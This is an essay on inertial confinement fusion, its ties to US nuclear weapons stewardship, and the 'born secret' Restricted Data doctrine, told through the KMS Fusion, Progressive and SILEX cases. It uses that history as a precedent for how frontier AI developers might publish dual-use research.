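# Fusion research, nuclear weapons secrecy and the publication of frontier AI research

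## What inertial confinement fusion is and why weapons laboratories study it

Inertial confinement fusion (ICF) produces nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, by compressing a small capsule of fuel so fast that its own inertia holds it together while it burns. It may one day generate electricity, and it lets physicists study matter at temperatures and pressures like those inside stars. In the United States, the agency that runs the largest ICF experiments also maintains the nuclear arsenal, because some of the same physics governs thermonuclear weapons. Governments have kept part of the field secret, allowed researchers to publish much of it, and relied on other safeguards where secrecy was not enough. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide what to do with results that bear on military or cyber capability, and they can use the long history of fusion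 research as a precedent.

### What happens in an experiment

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Inertial confinement fusion (ICF) experiments use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron. These products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the difference is released as energy. Tammy Ma, who directs a fusion institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, said in a session of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the fuel has to be dense enough and hot enough, and stay together long enough, for fusion.

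Magnetic machines such as the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel, meet those conditions by using magnetic fields to hold a thin gas of charged particles for a comparatively long time. ICF instead burns very dense fuel for a very short time. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told the same audience that magnetic fusion is "low and slow" and ICF "hot and fast".

The largest ICF machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser with 192 beams at Livermore. In a typical ignition experiment, or shot, the beams enter a hohlraum, a small can of gold or another heavy metal, and strike its inner wall rather than the fuel. The wall turns the laser light into X-rays, making the can what Gibson (2026), in *Targeting the future of fusion*, calls an X-ray "oven". The fuel capsule, about 2 millimetres across, hangs in the middle. The X-rays heat its outer surface until it blows off, and the recoil drives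 the rest of the capsule inwards. The fuel inside grows denser and hotter until fusion starts at the centre.

The new helium nuclei can heat the surrounding fuel until it fuses too, spreading the burn outwards, but the capsule is already starting to fly apart. Ignition means, roughly, that the burn spreads before the capsule flies apart. Researchers have not always agreed on a stricter definition. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) counts a shot as ignited if its gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy put in, is above one. It also describes two earlier stages, one at a gain of about 0.1, when heating from fusion has doubled the temperature at the centre, and one at about 0.3, when the burn begins to move into the colder fuel.

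The same review described the expected relation between laser energy and fusion yield as a cliff, in which the yield barely changes over most of the range and then a small increase in laser energy multiplies it. This makes ICF hard to forecast. John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed using lasers for ICF in the 1960s, thought about 1,000 joules would be enough for ignition, but the first shot to ignite used about two million.

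A laser can also shine directly on the capsule, with no hohlraum. This avoids the energy lost in making X-rays, but the beams have to be far more even. The University of Rochester built its Omega laser mainly for this direct approach, while NIF's designers chose the hohlraum.

### The end of testing

The end of nuclear testing made ICF a multi-billion-dollar government programme, though some physicists have always pursued it for energy alone.

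During the Cold War the United States produced about 70,000 warheads and carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) compares the tests to final exams for the warheads and their designers. Victor Reis was the Energy Department official who led the planning of what replaced the tests, so the article is an insider's account. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing. President Bill Clinton extended it, and the country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. Congress then told the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to preserve the nation's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. In August 1995 Clinton announced support for a "true zero-yield" test ban, a treaty that would forbid nuclear explosions of any size (Department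 of Energy, 2017).

This left the weapons laboratories with an ageing arsenal that they could not test by detonation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, counted 3,748 in 2023. Most date from the 1970s and 1980s, and NNSA notes that they were not designed to last indefinitely. Stockpile stewardship is the US programme for keeping these weapons reliable without explosive tests. Its staff inspect old warheads, run laboratory experiments on separate parts of the physics, and combine those parts in computer simulations.

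Plutonium is an example. When the programme began, many experts expected helium bubbles to gather into voids as the metal aged, making it swell and weaken. Scientists at Livermore and at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico studied old and artificially aged samples and found no such swelling. In 2006 they estimated that most of the plutonium cores in the arsenal would last 85 years or more. Reis and colleagues write that data on aged plutonium under the full conditions of a weapon were still incomplete ten years later.

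NIF was Livermore's share of the new programme. Each of the three weapons laboratories (the third is Sandia, also in New Mexico) received one large project and a dedicated supercomputer, and the planners estimated that the whole programme would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as testing had. The scientific case for a giant laser rested on the similarity between a hohlraum, where X-rays compress a capsule, and a thermonuclear weapon, where X-rays from a fission explosion supply the energy that sets off a second, fusion stage. The scales are vastly different, but in both cases the designer has to predict how very hot matter flows while X-rays push and heat it, which physicists call radiation hydrodynamics. The National Research Council committee expected NIF to come closer to weapon conditions in many respects than any other facility, and thought that this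 would reduce the uncertainty in weapons calculations without removing it.

The planners were also concerned that weapons designers would lose their skills without tests, and that outsiders could not tell whether they still had them. Building and running NIF was about as hard as underground testing. Reis and colleagues argue that because much ICF work is publishable, weapons scientists could work alongside academics, which helped to maintain public confidence in their abilities. The openness of ICF was therefore useful to the weapons programme, which complicates the common view that secrecy divides military from civilian science.

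Some doubted that stewardship would work. When the Senate considered the test ban treaty in 1999, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote that the scientific case for doing without tests "simply has not been made". The Senate declined to ratify the treaty, which has still not come into force. The moratorium is now under strain. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball wrote that President Donald Trump had threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis", after US accusations that China and Russia had carried out very small explosions. Kimball noted that no independent body had confirmed the accusations.

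### Ignition

The government put NIF's cost at $1.148 billion when the National Research Council reviewed the plan. By the time the laser came close to its goal, Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* put the figure at $3.5 billion. For years NIF did not achieve ignition, although computer simulations in the 1990s had suggested that it would. Small flaws distorted the implosion much more than anyone had appreciated, and even the 110-nanometre-thick plastic membrane that held the capsule in place could disturb it. Then, in August 2021, a shot released 1.3 megajoules, against a previous record of 0.17, which confirmed that the energy released rises steeply near ignition.

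On 5 December 2022 NIF's laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released a little over 3.1, a gain of about 1.5, according to *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* by the shot's lead designer, Kritcher (2023). The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) account of the journal paper calls this the first unambiguous target gain in the laboratory with any fusion method. Target gain counts only the laser energy delivered to the target. Kritcher's slides put the electricity that the laser drew from the wall at more than 300 to 400 megajoules, roughly a hundred times the energy fusion released, so the shot was far from what a power plant would need.

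The record has since risen several times. On 7 April 2025 a shot produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of just over four, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report (2026). The previous best, from February 2024, was 5.2 megajoules. Debris from the shots damages the final optics, and the laboratory has temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs them. In April 2026 NNSA (2026) approved the next stage of an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules. Its chart of the expected benefit shows the cliff again, with 20% more laser energy yielding 300% more fusion output. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, expects yields above 30 megajoules once the upgrade begins operating in 2032, if it is funded.

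Weapons scientists want those higher yields for their own reasons. In Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, a physicist called ignition "a necessary but not sufficient condition for stewardship", because stewardship needs higher gain. An igniting capsule gives off an intense burst of neutrons, which weapons scientists already use. In October 2025, Livermore exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to such a burst to help judge whether the W87-1, a warhead under development, would survive an enemy's nuclear explosion. Brunton, who directs NIF, lists this work in the same set of slides as the year's experiments on stars.

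### Three kinds of overlap

Knowledge, equipment and skills are called dual-use when they serve both civilian and military ends, and NIF is an obvious case. The term loosely covers at least three situations. Two fields may share knowledge, so that a fact or method discovered in one is useful in the other. They may share facilities and people, even where their results have little in common. Or they may share customers, when a military buyer wants what a civilian developer sells. The difference matters for secrecy because withholding a paper can limit shared knowledge but does not remove shared facilities, staff or customers.

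NIF's astrophysics projects for 2026 include a study led from the University of Nevada, Reno, of iron plasmas like those in the disks around black holes, work from Stanford and Livermore on white dwarf stars, and an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the reactions that power massive stars. The university groups use the same laser and many of the same instruments as the weapons programme, and some of the project leaders are Livermore employees.

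The overlap of knowledge between astrophysics and weapons research is harder to pin down. Opacity, a measure of how strongly hot matter blocks X-rays, matters in stars. Simulations of weapons need opacities too, and Brunton calls the experimental data for checking them "very sparse". NIF has a new instrument for measuring opacity and has used it on iron, partly to check unexpected results from another machine. A good measurement of iron at high temperature improves models of both the sun and the arsenal. An astronomer's paper does not necessarily contain a weapon secret, because it reports one property of one material and a reader would need much more to make military use of it. The two fields have almost no customers in common, since an academic who wants to understand black holes has nothing to sell to NNSA. Critics of NIF did worry that it would help to spread weapons knowledge, but that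 dispute was more about the facility as a whole than about the study of any single star.

Livermore's MARBL is a program that simulates several kinds of physics at once in three dimensions, and ICF designers use it to try out capsules before anyone makes them. The knowledge used in ICF and weapons research overlaps most in codes like this. Unlike a paper, a code lets its user work out new results, including ones its developers never considered. The stewardship programme depends on this ability, because it replaced explosive tests with simulations that scientists check against experiments. Reis and colleagues report that many ICF findings are now important parts of the radiation-hydrodynamics models, and that the ICF facilities let weapons scientists practise on problems that "closely parallel" those of the stockpile. How sensitive a given code is depends on which models and data it contains,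 and US law makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it.

A code is also much easier to move than a laser. It still needs a large computer, but the weapons programme did more than most to make those common. In 1993 its planners reckoned that they had ten years to make computers ten thousand times faster than the best of the day. They pushed manufacturers towards machines with thousands of processors working in parallel, and that design became the world standard for high-performance computing. The skill needed to run a code may also be falling. Livermore's annual report describes a tool built on a large language model, a type of AI that works with text. Given a human designer's hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a request in plain English, the tool wrote the complete input for MARBL, ran thousands of simulations and arrived at a new target design. The laboratory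 developed it for ICF and its users were experts, but it replaces specialist labour that running a code used to require.

### Pacific Fusion and the weapons market

Shared customers are the newest form of overlap, and the clearest example is Pacific Fusion, a fusion company that compresses its fuel with pulses of electricity instead of a laser. In August 2026 it broke ground on a $1 billion campus in Albuquerque, where it plans to reach net facility gain by 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026). Net facility gain means producing more energy from fusion than the whole machine stores before a shot, which is a much harder test than NIF's target gain. In November New Mexico granted the radioactive materials licence that the company needs to run the machine, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New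 Mexico campus* (2026).

Much of the press covered the plant as an energy project, but Heather Somerville described its weapons uses in The Wall Street Journal on 9 September 2026. Her article is available in abridged form as nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). She reported that the plant will subject weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade, and will help the government maintain old warheads and design new ones. On the day of the groundbreaking, the company signed a memorandum of understanding with NNSA (2026) on high-yield fusion. The agreement commits no money and names no projects, so NNSA is a likely customer but not yet a paying one.

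The weapons market may come first because a weapons scientist who wants to irradiate a component needs only one successful shot. Dinneen (2026), in *Fusion energy's pivot to nuclear weapons*, points out that the machine will not generate electricity, and that a power plant would have to reload and fire about once a second, which nobody knows how to do. The government also lacks a machine of its own for irradiating components this way. Brunton's slides place a NIF successor with yields above 200 megajoules in the 2040s, and it is unclear whether the Energy Department will pay for a major upgrade of Sandia's Z machine, the pulsed-power device near Pacific Fusion's site.

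In July 2026 the company announced a milestone for a prototype that Livermore had designed and built (POWER, 2026). Dinneen describes leading researchers leaving the laboratories for fusion companies that pay better and offer a mission with no link to weapons. Some of those companies now do weapons-related work themselves. Fuse Energy advertises nuclear effects testing as a source of revenue on the way to commercial fusion, and Xcimer Energy is working on laser weapons while it plans to generate electricity. Two former directors of Sandia wrote in July that commercial fusion and stockpile stewardship depend on the same technologies, and that it would be foolish to waste this alignment.

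That last claim comes from people with a stake in the weapons laboratories, and it probably overstates the match, since a power plant needs cheap fuel capsules and a high rate of fire, and a test machine doesn't. But there is also political pressure to use private ICF work for defence. Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler argue for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the government should invest in ICF through private partners to deter China. An opinion article, The Wall Street Journal's *China May Grab a Lead in the Race for Military Fusion* (2026), puts China's spending on ICF at its weapons laboratories at close to $10 billion. A company in Pacific Fusion's position could publish every equation it uses and still be part of a weapons programme, or keep everything secret for commercial reasons without improving anyone's security.

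### The comparison with AI

All three overlaps have counterparts in AI, which is why people compare the fields. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Capability research is research that makes AI models more capable or finds out what they can do. Much of it is dual use because the knowledge is shared. For example, training that makes a model better at writing software also tends to make it better at finding flaws in software. The same staff and computers produce the model for every purpose, and both governments and ordinary firms buy access. Since AI models found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, developers have also held particular results that could do damage in the wrong hands. They have had to decide what to release with only a young publication norm to guide them. A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, and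 what they leave out. ICF researchers have worked for decades in a field where some results are open and neighbouring ones are secret. But governments owned their laboratories and the bombs, while private companies build most frontier AI models.

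## Information that is secret from the moment it exists

In the United States, officials classify most secrets one at a time. Someone with the authority decides that releasing a document or a fact would damage national security, and marks it secret. Presidents set the rules by executive order. The rules cover only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced on its behalf, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Under these rules, officials cannot classify even an alarming result if a physicist works it out at home without government money or documents.

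Nuclear information is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data the government has declassified. Congress did not limit the category by who produced or owns the data, which leaves open whether it covers what an AI model produces.

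*Security Classification of Information*, a history by the classification specialist Quist, explains that information fitting the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, even if nobody has marked it. People in the field call it "born secret" or "born classified". Officials still have to judge whether a given fact fits the definition, as Quist admits, but a fact that fits is secret until an official releases it. Other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act does not forbid having a dangerous idea, but it does forbid passing the idea to an unauthorised person. Secrecy News gave the example of a citizen who scribbles a bomb design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

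### A rule written for a monopoly

Congress's first draft, from December 1945, was narrower. It would have left basic science open and controlled only the related technical information. One witness told the senators that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and Congress could not find a workable line between them. In early 1946, news of Soviet spying strengthened the case for tight control, and the final Act covered nearly everything.

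At first this restricted few outsiders because, as Quist points out, almost all American atomic information came from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, or from the facilities of its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). With conventional weapons, private firms developed ideas and then tried to sell them to the government, so officials could not treat that information as secret from the moment it existed.

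In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private industry. It also made declassification easier by letting the AEC release data that posed no "undue risk", where before the AEC had to find no adverse effect. But Congress left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, rewording it only with fusion fuels in mind. By the 1960s, private researchers could work in a field where the law still treated every discovery as if a government laboratory had made it.

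### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had advised Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how thermonuclear weapons worked. In 1968 the AEC sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union, and he came home convinced that lasers were worth studying. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on research by the historian Alex Wellerstein, the AEC was not interested, so he took money from the Defense Department instead, though Brueckner himself remembered an AEC grant. His computer model predicted far more fusion than he had expected. He took the idea to Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur whose company, KMS Industries, already employed him as a consultant.

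Neither man knew that Nuckolls had been working on laser fusion at Livermore since 1960. The laboratory had paused the project in 1961, when the Soviet Union stepped up its weapons tests, and had kept it secret because it resembled the hydrogen bomb.

In Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner recalled telling the AEC's director of classification that he had new results, and the director advising him to protect them with patents. He filed three applications in 1969, according to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy (Inference, 2021). That October the AEC ordered Brueckner and Siegel to stop work immediately. Officials thought the idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb, and they suspected Brueckner of profiting privately from what he had learned as a government contractor. Scienceline reports that they also threatened him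 with jail.

With Siegel's encouragement, Brueckner appealed to the commissioners. Their chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had said in a 1965 speech that science "cannot for long be kept under lock and key". He let KMS go ahead under secrecy rules, and Brueckner's papers suggest that only American citizens could join the project. In 2008 Brueckner recalled a delay of a few months and described the AEC as strict but reasonable. Wellerstein added a note to this answer saying that the letters from the time had given him a different impression.

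Siegel was less patient. He leaked word of his company's important technology to reporters and told them that the government was trying to silence him. In May 1972 the AEC responded by letting Nuckolls talk about laser fusion at a public conference for the first time. In September Nuckolls and three colleagues published a bare outline of the method in Nature. Most of the rest of the field stayed secret until declassification began in 1993, but the outline let anyone take up the idea, and KMS lost much of its lead. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had been very upset, because Nuckolls could publish things that secrecy had kept out of Brueckner's own papers.

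The disclosure seems to have had causes besides Siegel's press campaign. In an account by Inverse, Wellerstein says others were starting to work out the basic idea by the late 1960s, and Inverse links the release of Nuckolls's early work to Brueckner's patent applications. Groups in France, Italy and the Soviet Union were also publishing on laser heating, but not on compression.

On 13 May 1974 KMS announced that it had detected what it believed were fusion neutrons from a laser-driven implosion, as Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported. But Brueckner had expected ignition with about 1,000 joules, the same figure as Nuckolls, and he later said that he was wrong by a factor of a thousand. He returned to his university that year, according to an August 1974 report in Physics Today, though Scienceline places his departure after Siegel's death.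 Siegel went to Washington to seek federal support. In March 1975 he collapsed with a stroke while testifying to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and he died the next day, according to The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*.

It is still hard to say whether Brueckner took the idea from the weapons programme. James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused him of stealing it. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had not been thinking of the bomb when he set up his calculations, and that he still did not know whether the laboratories had got there first. Wellerstein notes that Ray Kidder, a physicist who knew the Livermore work, says flatly that they had. Brueckner conceded, though, that his knowledge of the bomb had probably shaped his early designs in some way. This falls well short of theft, but it means that KMS is not a clear case of an outsider discovering a secret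 independently.

Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Energy Department's classification office, told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that officials had considered some of KMS's technology classified. He also called a popular online account of the case "inaccurate in many ways". FAS did not report which parts he disputed, so some details of the case are uncertain.

### The Progressive and SILEX

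In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department had taken over the AEC's secrecy powers. The officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused. On 26 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge barred it from publishing the disputed parts. As far as the judge knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

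James Goodale, a columnist on media law, had pointed out a few days earlier in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government's theory was unusual because the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Under the Act, it only had to show that the information fit the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

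The government's case weakened on appeal. When a student newspaper printed a paper on the same subject by Chuck Hansen, an independent researcher, the government declared the case moot. Wellerstein calls this an obvious attempt to end the case before a bad ruling (*H-bomb headaches*, 2015). The Progressive ran Morland's article that November (Middle Tennessee State University, *United States v. Progressive Inc*).

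The Australian company Silex Systems began developing SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers, in 1992, and the American company USEC bought the rights to develop it further in 1996. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that fissions most readily, and it can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of the process as "privately generated" Restricted Data. The owners did not contest the decision.

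This was the first use of a 1998 rule. Public interest groups had objected to the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and the department responded by reserving such decisions for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who must make them in writing and announce them. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many earlier cases there were. FAS's newsletter at first described SILEX as unique, then published a correction after the head of the classification office remembered at least one other case and Siebert mentioned KMS.

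FAS also distinguishes Morland's article, which concerned things the government already knew and had classified, from SILEX, which was a new invention. KMS was somewhere in between, because the government already had the idea but the man who brought it forward said he had reached it by himself.

### The case for the rule

The argument for born secrecy is roughly that some knowledge is dangerous whoever produces it, so a rule based on ownership would miss much of the danger. It also assumes that officials can recognise such knowledge, that they can keep it secret without revealing it in the process, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh the harm to science, business and free speech. If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, either altogether or in a particular case.

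### Is the knowledge dangerous whoever has it?

This premise is the easiest to accept. A fact about how to enrich uranium is equally useful to anyone who learns it, and keeping the government's copy secret achieves little if the same information is on sale. The best historical example is from 1940, before there was any law on the matter, when American physicists voluntarily withheld a paper showing that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

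SILEX, a method of enriching uranium, fits the premise well. Bernstein argues in Inference that the information needed to make a nuclear weapon has long been in circulation, and that controlling the spread of weapons means controlling the production of fissile material. If he is right, a new enrichment method deserves secrecy more than an article on bomb design does.

The KMS case fits this doctrine badly, because the AEC published an outline of laser fusion less than three years after ordering Brueckner to stop working on it. Either the idea was never as dangerous as officials had thought, or it had become less dangerous as other people caught up.

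Defenders of the rule would answer that information can be dangerous without being enough to build a bomb, and that even a short delay has value. The judge in the Progressive case accepted that Morland's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he worried that it might help a medium-sized nation move faster and avoid blind alleys. Only five countries had the weapon in 1979, some twenty-six years after the first American test. Delay may have value in laser fusion too, but nobody in the KMS story has pointed to a weapons programme that the delay slowed.

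### Can officials recognise it?

Someone has to notice a dangerous fact before anyone can protect it, and the inventor is often best placed to notice. Brueckner did come forward, but got confusing answers. The AEC sent him to the conference, took little interest in what he brought back, advised him to patent it and then told him to stop. Once its scientists had the patent applications, they readily saw the resemblance to secret work, but they could not show in public that they had got there first. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, Wellerstein writes that secrecy let Brueckner argue that his invention was independent and arguably the first.

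The AEC had already given up on secrecy from birth for enrichment. Researchers could work openly on most new methods of separating isotopes until one showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist remarks that such information becomes secret only at "adolescence". A 1972 notice asked anyone who had demonstrated a new separation process to contact the AEC for guidance. This seems more realistic for private research, because nobody can tell at the start whether a method will work. But it depends on inventors reporting their own work, and whatever they have published by then stays public. SILEX had been in development for nine years when the Secretary of Energy classified parts of it.

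In the Progressive case, officials reached their verdict on the article within two days of receiving it, but outside experts then disagreed about it at length. The magazine's side argued that any diligent person could find the information. The government replied that scattered public facts can become a secret when a writer selects and combines them. The judge sided with the government but said that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" about it. If so, it is hard to see how a publisher could reliably know whether an article contained secret information.

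Defenders reply that officials who wrongly keep a harmless fact secret can release it later, but nobody can take back a dangerous fact once it is out. There is some evidence for this. Quist recounts that officials declassified a great deal between 1955 and 1978, partly to promote commercial nuclear power, and that some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than anyone had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern, and in 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department new powers to control some of the declassified information.

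Since 1998, however, the department's own regulations have directed officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Quist questions whether the Act allows this, because under the Act the information is already secret and officials can only release it. The regulation is probably the better policy, but it fits awkwardly with a law that presumes secrecy.

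### Can officials enforce secrecy without giving the secret away?

The AEC saw this problem early, and under its first chairman it adopted a policy of "no comment" on what outsiders published about weapons because, as Wellerstein explains, telling outsiders that they have hit on classified information is itself a disclosure. The AEC did sometimes approach editors privately. In 1950 it had passages cut from a Scientific American article by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on secret weapons research, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. An author with no access to secrets had made some of the same points in the magazine a month earlier, but the AEC worried that readers would take Bethe's word as inside knowledge. The AEC's intervention gave Scientific American a good deal of publicity.

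Siegel understood the value of that sort of publicity. An order to stop gave him a story for reporters that made his company sound important. The Progressive gained even more. By suing, the government told everyone that the article was worth suppressing, and Wellerstein writes that Morland's version later became the standard public account. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2015, when the Energy Department asked Ken Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, to remove about a tenth of his history of the project. Ford refused and published it. Wellerstein, who had helped with the manuscript, thought the department's demands had only drawn attention to the book.

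The SILEX notice identified the process and confirmed that parts of it were worth protecting, but it contained no technical detail, so a competitor would have learned little from it.

But secrecy leaves few traces when it works, so the famous failures are a poor guide to how often the rule fails. Scientific American did as the AEC asked. In the 1960s, four companies that had started private research on gas centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium, stopped at the AEC's request. SILEX's owners agreed to classification. Quist notes that the Progressive case is the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

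The centrifuge firms complied, and had reason to, since they worked under AEC permits and a uranium enrichment business cannot get far without federal approval. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to expose the secrecy system and needed nothing from it. Siegel had mixed motives, since he needed the government's permission and later its money, but press attention was also useful to him. The rule seems to work much better on people who have a continuing relationship with the government.

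### Is the cost acceptable?

In the KMS case, secrecy caused little delay. Brueckner estimated that it slowed the work by only a few months, and with the lasers of the 1970s the company could not have built a working power plant under any rules. The commercial harm was greater. The AEC, whose own laboratories were competing with KMS, decided both what KMS could say and when the AEC's scientists could publish. Brueckner filed one of his patents in July 1970 and received it in October 1981, although secrecy may not account for the whole eleven years. Private investors also paid for work on an idea that Livermore had studied for years and could not tell them about.

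Energy Department rules now forbid officials to classify information in order to restrain competition (*10 C.F.R. Subpart B*). Such a rule might not have helped KMS, because AEC officials may have sincerely believed the work was dangerous. A defender could add that the company did get permission, and that the rivalry was good for the field. Brueckner thought KMS had spurred the AEC's own laser fusion work.

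SILEX is also the defenders' best example here. FAS reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina that would use the process, so classification did not end the commercial project. FAS and other arms control advocates had opposed the plant because they feared that the technology would spread. Without clearances, they had to make their case without examining the sensitive parts of the process.

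The Progressive case raised the same difficulty more sharply. In June 1979 Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio that the injunction stopped him from discussing the article's contents, or even from confirming or denying what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public. The judge had seen no plausible reason why people needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right about nuclear policy in general. But the magazine also wanted to show that the government was guarding things that were no longer secret, and readers can hardly judge that claim without comparing the article with what is already in libraries.

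The judge rested his decision on a "disparity of risk". Someone could later correct the mistake of wrongly silencing a magazine, but he thought that wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a nuclear war. This is the most serious argument for the rule, and it explains why defenders will tolerate many errors on the side of secrecy. But it can justify almost any restraint if the feared disaster is large enough, and it does little to establish how likely the disaster is. The judge himself was uneasy about the injunction. He offered both sides a panel of mediators before issuing it, and wrote that he would do so "regretfully".

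No higher court has settled whether he was right. The government abandoned the Progressive case before an appeals court could rule, and SILEX's owners never challenged its classification. Steven Aftergood, who wrote FAS's newsletter, reported in 2001 that the courts had not tested whether such controls on private information were constitutional. Twenty years later, reviewing Wellerstein's book for FAS, he still called the policy "constitutionally questionable".

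## How the line between open and secret fusion research was moved

The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret by default, and officials then release it, usually a piece at a time but occasionally a whole subject at once. According to the Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), an official list of such decisions since 1946, the AEC opened all its research on controlled thermonuclear reactors in 1959, which at the time meant magnetic machines. The government never opened inertial confinement fusion (ICF) all at once. Since 1972 ICF scientists have been able to publish general work while particulars have stayed secret. Under the rules of 1990, for example, a laboratory could publish an approved sketch of a hohlraum with a fuel capsule inside it, but without any dimensions.

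### Who applies the rules

A classification guide lists which facts in a field are open, which are secret, and how highly the secret ones are classified. At the Department of Energy, a policy guide sets the general rules, programme guides apply them to a subject, and local guides apply the programme guides to the work of one laboratory or factory. The department's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), written by a contractor, counted more than 800 guides.

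About 5,000 people in the department and its contractors had the authority to decide whether a document was secret, according to *A Description of the Current System*, a chapter of a 1995 National Research Council report. When a scientist at a weapons laboratory writes a paper, one of these people checks it against the guide before publication, which is a kind of prepublication review. If the guide leaves room for doubt, the reviewer can ask the local classification officer or headquarters. The reviewer mostly matches facts to entries in the guide rather than judging afresh how dangerous the paper is, because senior officials made that judgement when they approved the guide.

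The rules apply to individual facts, and a document usually contains many. If one line of a long report is secret, the whole report stays secret until someone deletes the line. Officials can therefore declassify a fact without any document becoming public. Documents also keep their old markings until someone reviews them. In 1995 the department put its holdings at about 280 million classified pages, and the committee estimated that checking them by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years. The committee suggested using artificial intelligence to sort them.

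Many ICF entries in the department's list give a general release and then the exceptions. In 1993 officials released the techniques for making ICF targets, except those that would reveal a secret target or weapon design. Others do the reverse. In 1990 everything about one class of capsules stayed secret except a few facts, such as the energy of the laser and the total energy released. For one measure of how far the fuel had been compressed, scientists could publish the value they measured but not the one they calculated, presumably because good calculations would reveal something about the secret computer codes behind them.

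People outside the system cannot easily find out where the line is. Some volumes of the guide are secret, because a precise list of secrets would reveal many of them. The department publishes its list of declassified facts, but only officials it has certified may use that list to release a document, and only when they have no other guidance.

### Four bulletins on lasers

In the early years of laser fusion, classification rules changed too fast for a settled guide. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued at least four classification bulletins on lasers between April 1969 and the end of 1970. *Lasers and Laser Applications* (1969), dated 18 April, replaced an earlier bulletin and came out of a Washington meeting at which the AEC, the Defense Department and their contractors agreed on one policy for both agencies' laser work. On 20 June the AEC replaced it with another bulletin of the same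 title. *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) followed on 27 July. It was replaced by *Lasers and Their Applications* (1970), which is dated 5 October, although an online archive files it under 15 December.

The bulletins were short lists of lasers and experiments, with a level of secrecy beside each entry and notes on related work that stayed open. Under the first bulletin, a powerful laser might be an ordinary military secret, but it became Restricted Data if the circumstances of its development pointed to a use in weapons or other secret nuclear work. Even when the laser remained an ordinary military secret, its connection with such work was Restricted Data. By July 1970 the AEC was listing theoretical calculations as well as experiments. It numbered the copies of the October bulletin, which suggests that it considered the rules themselves sensitive.

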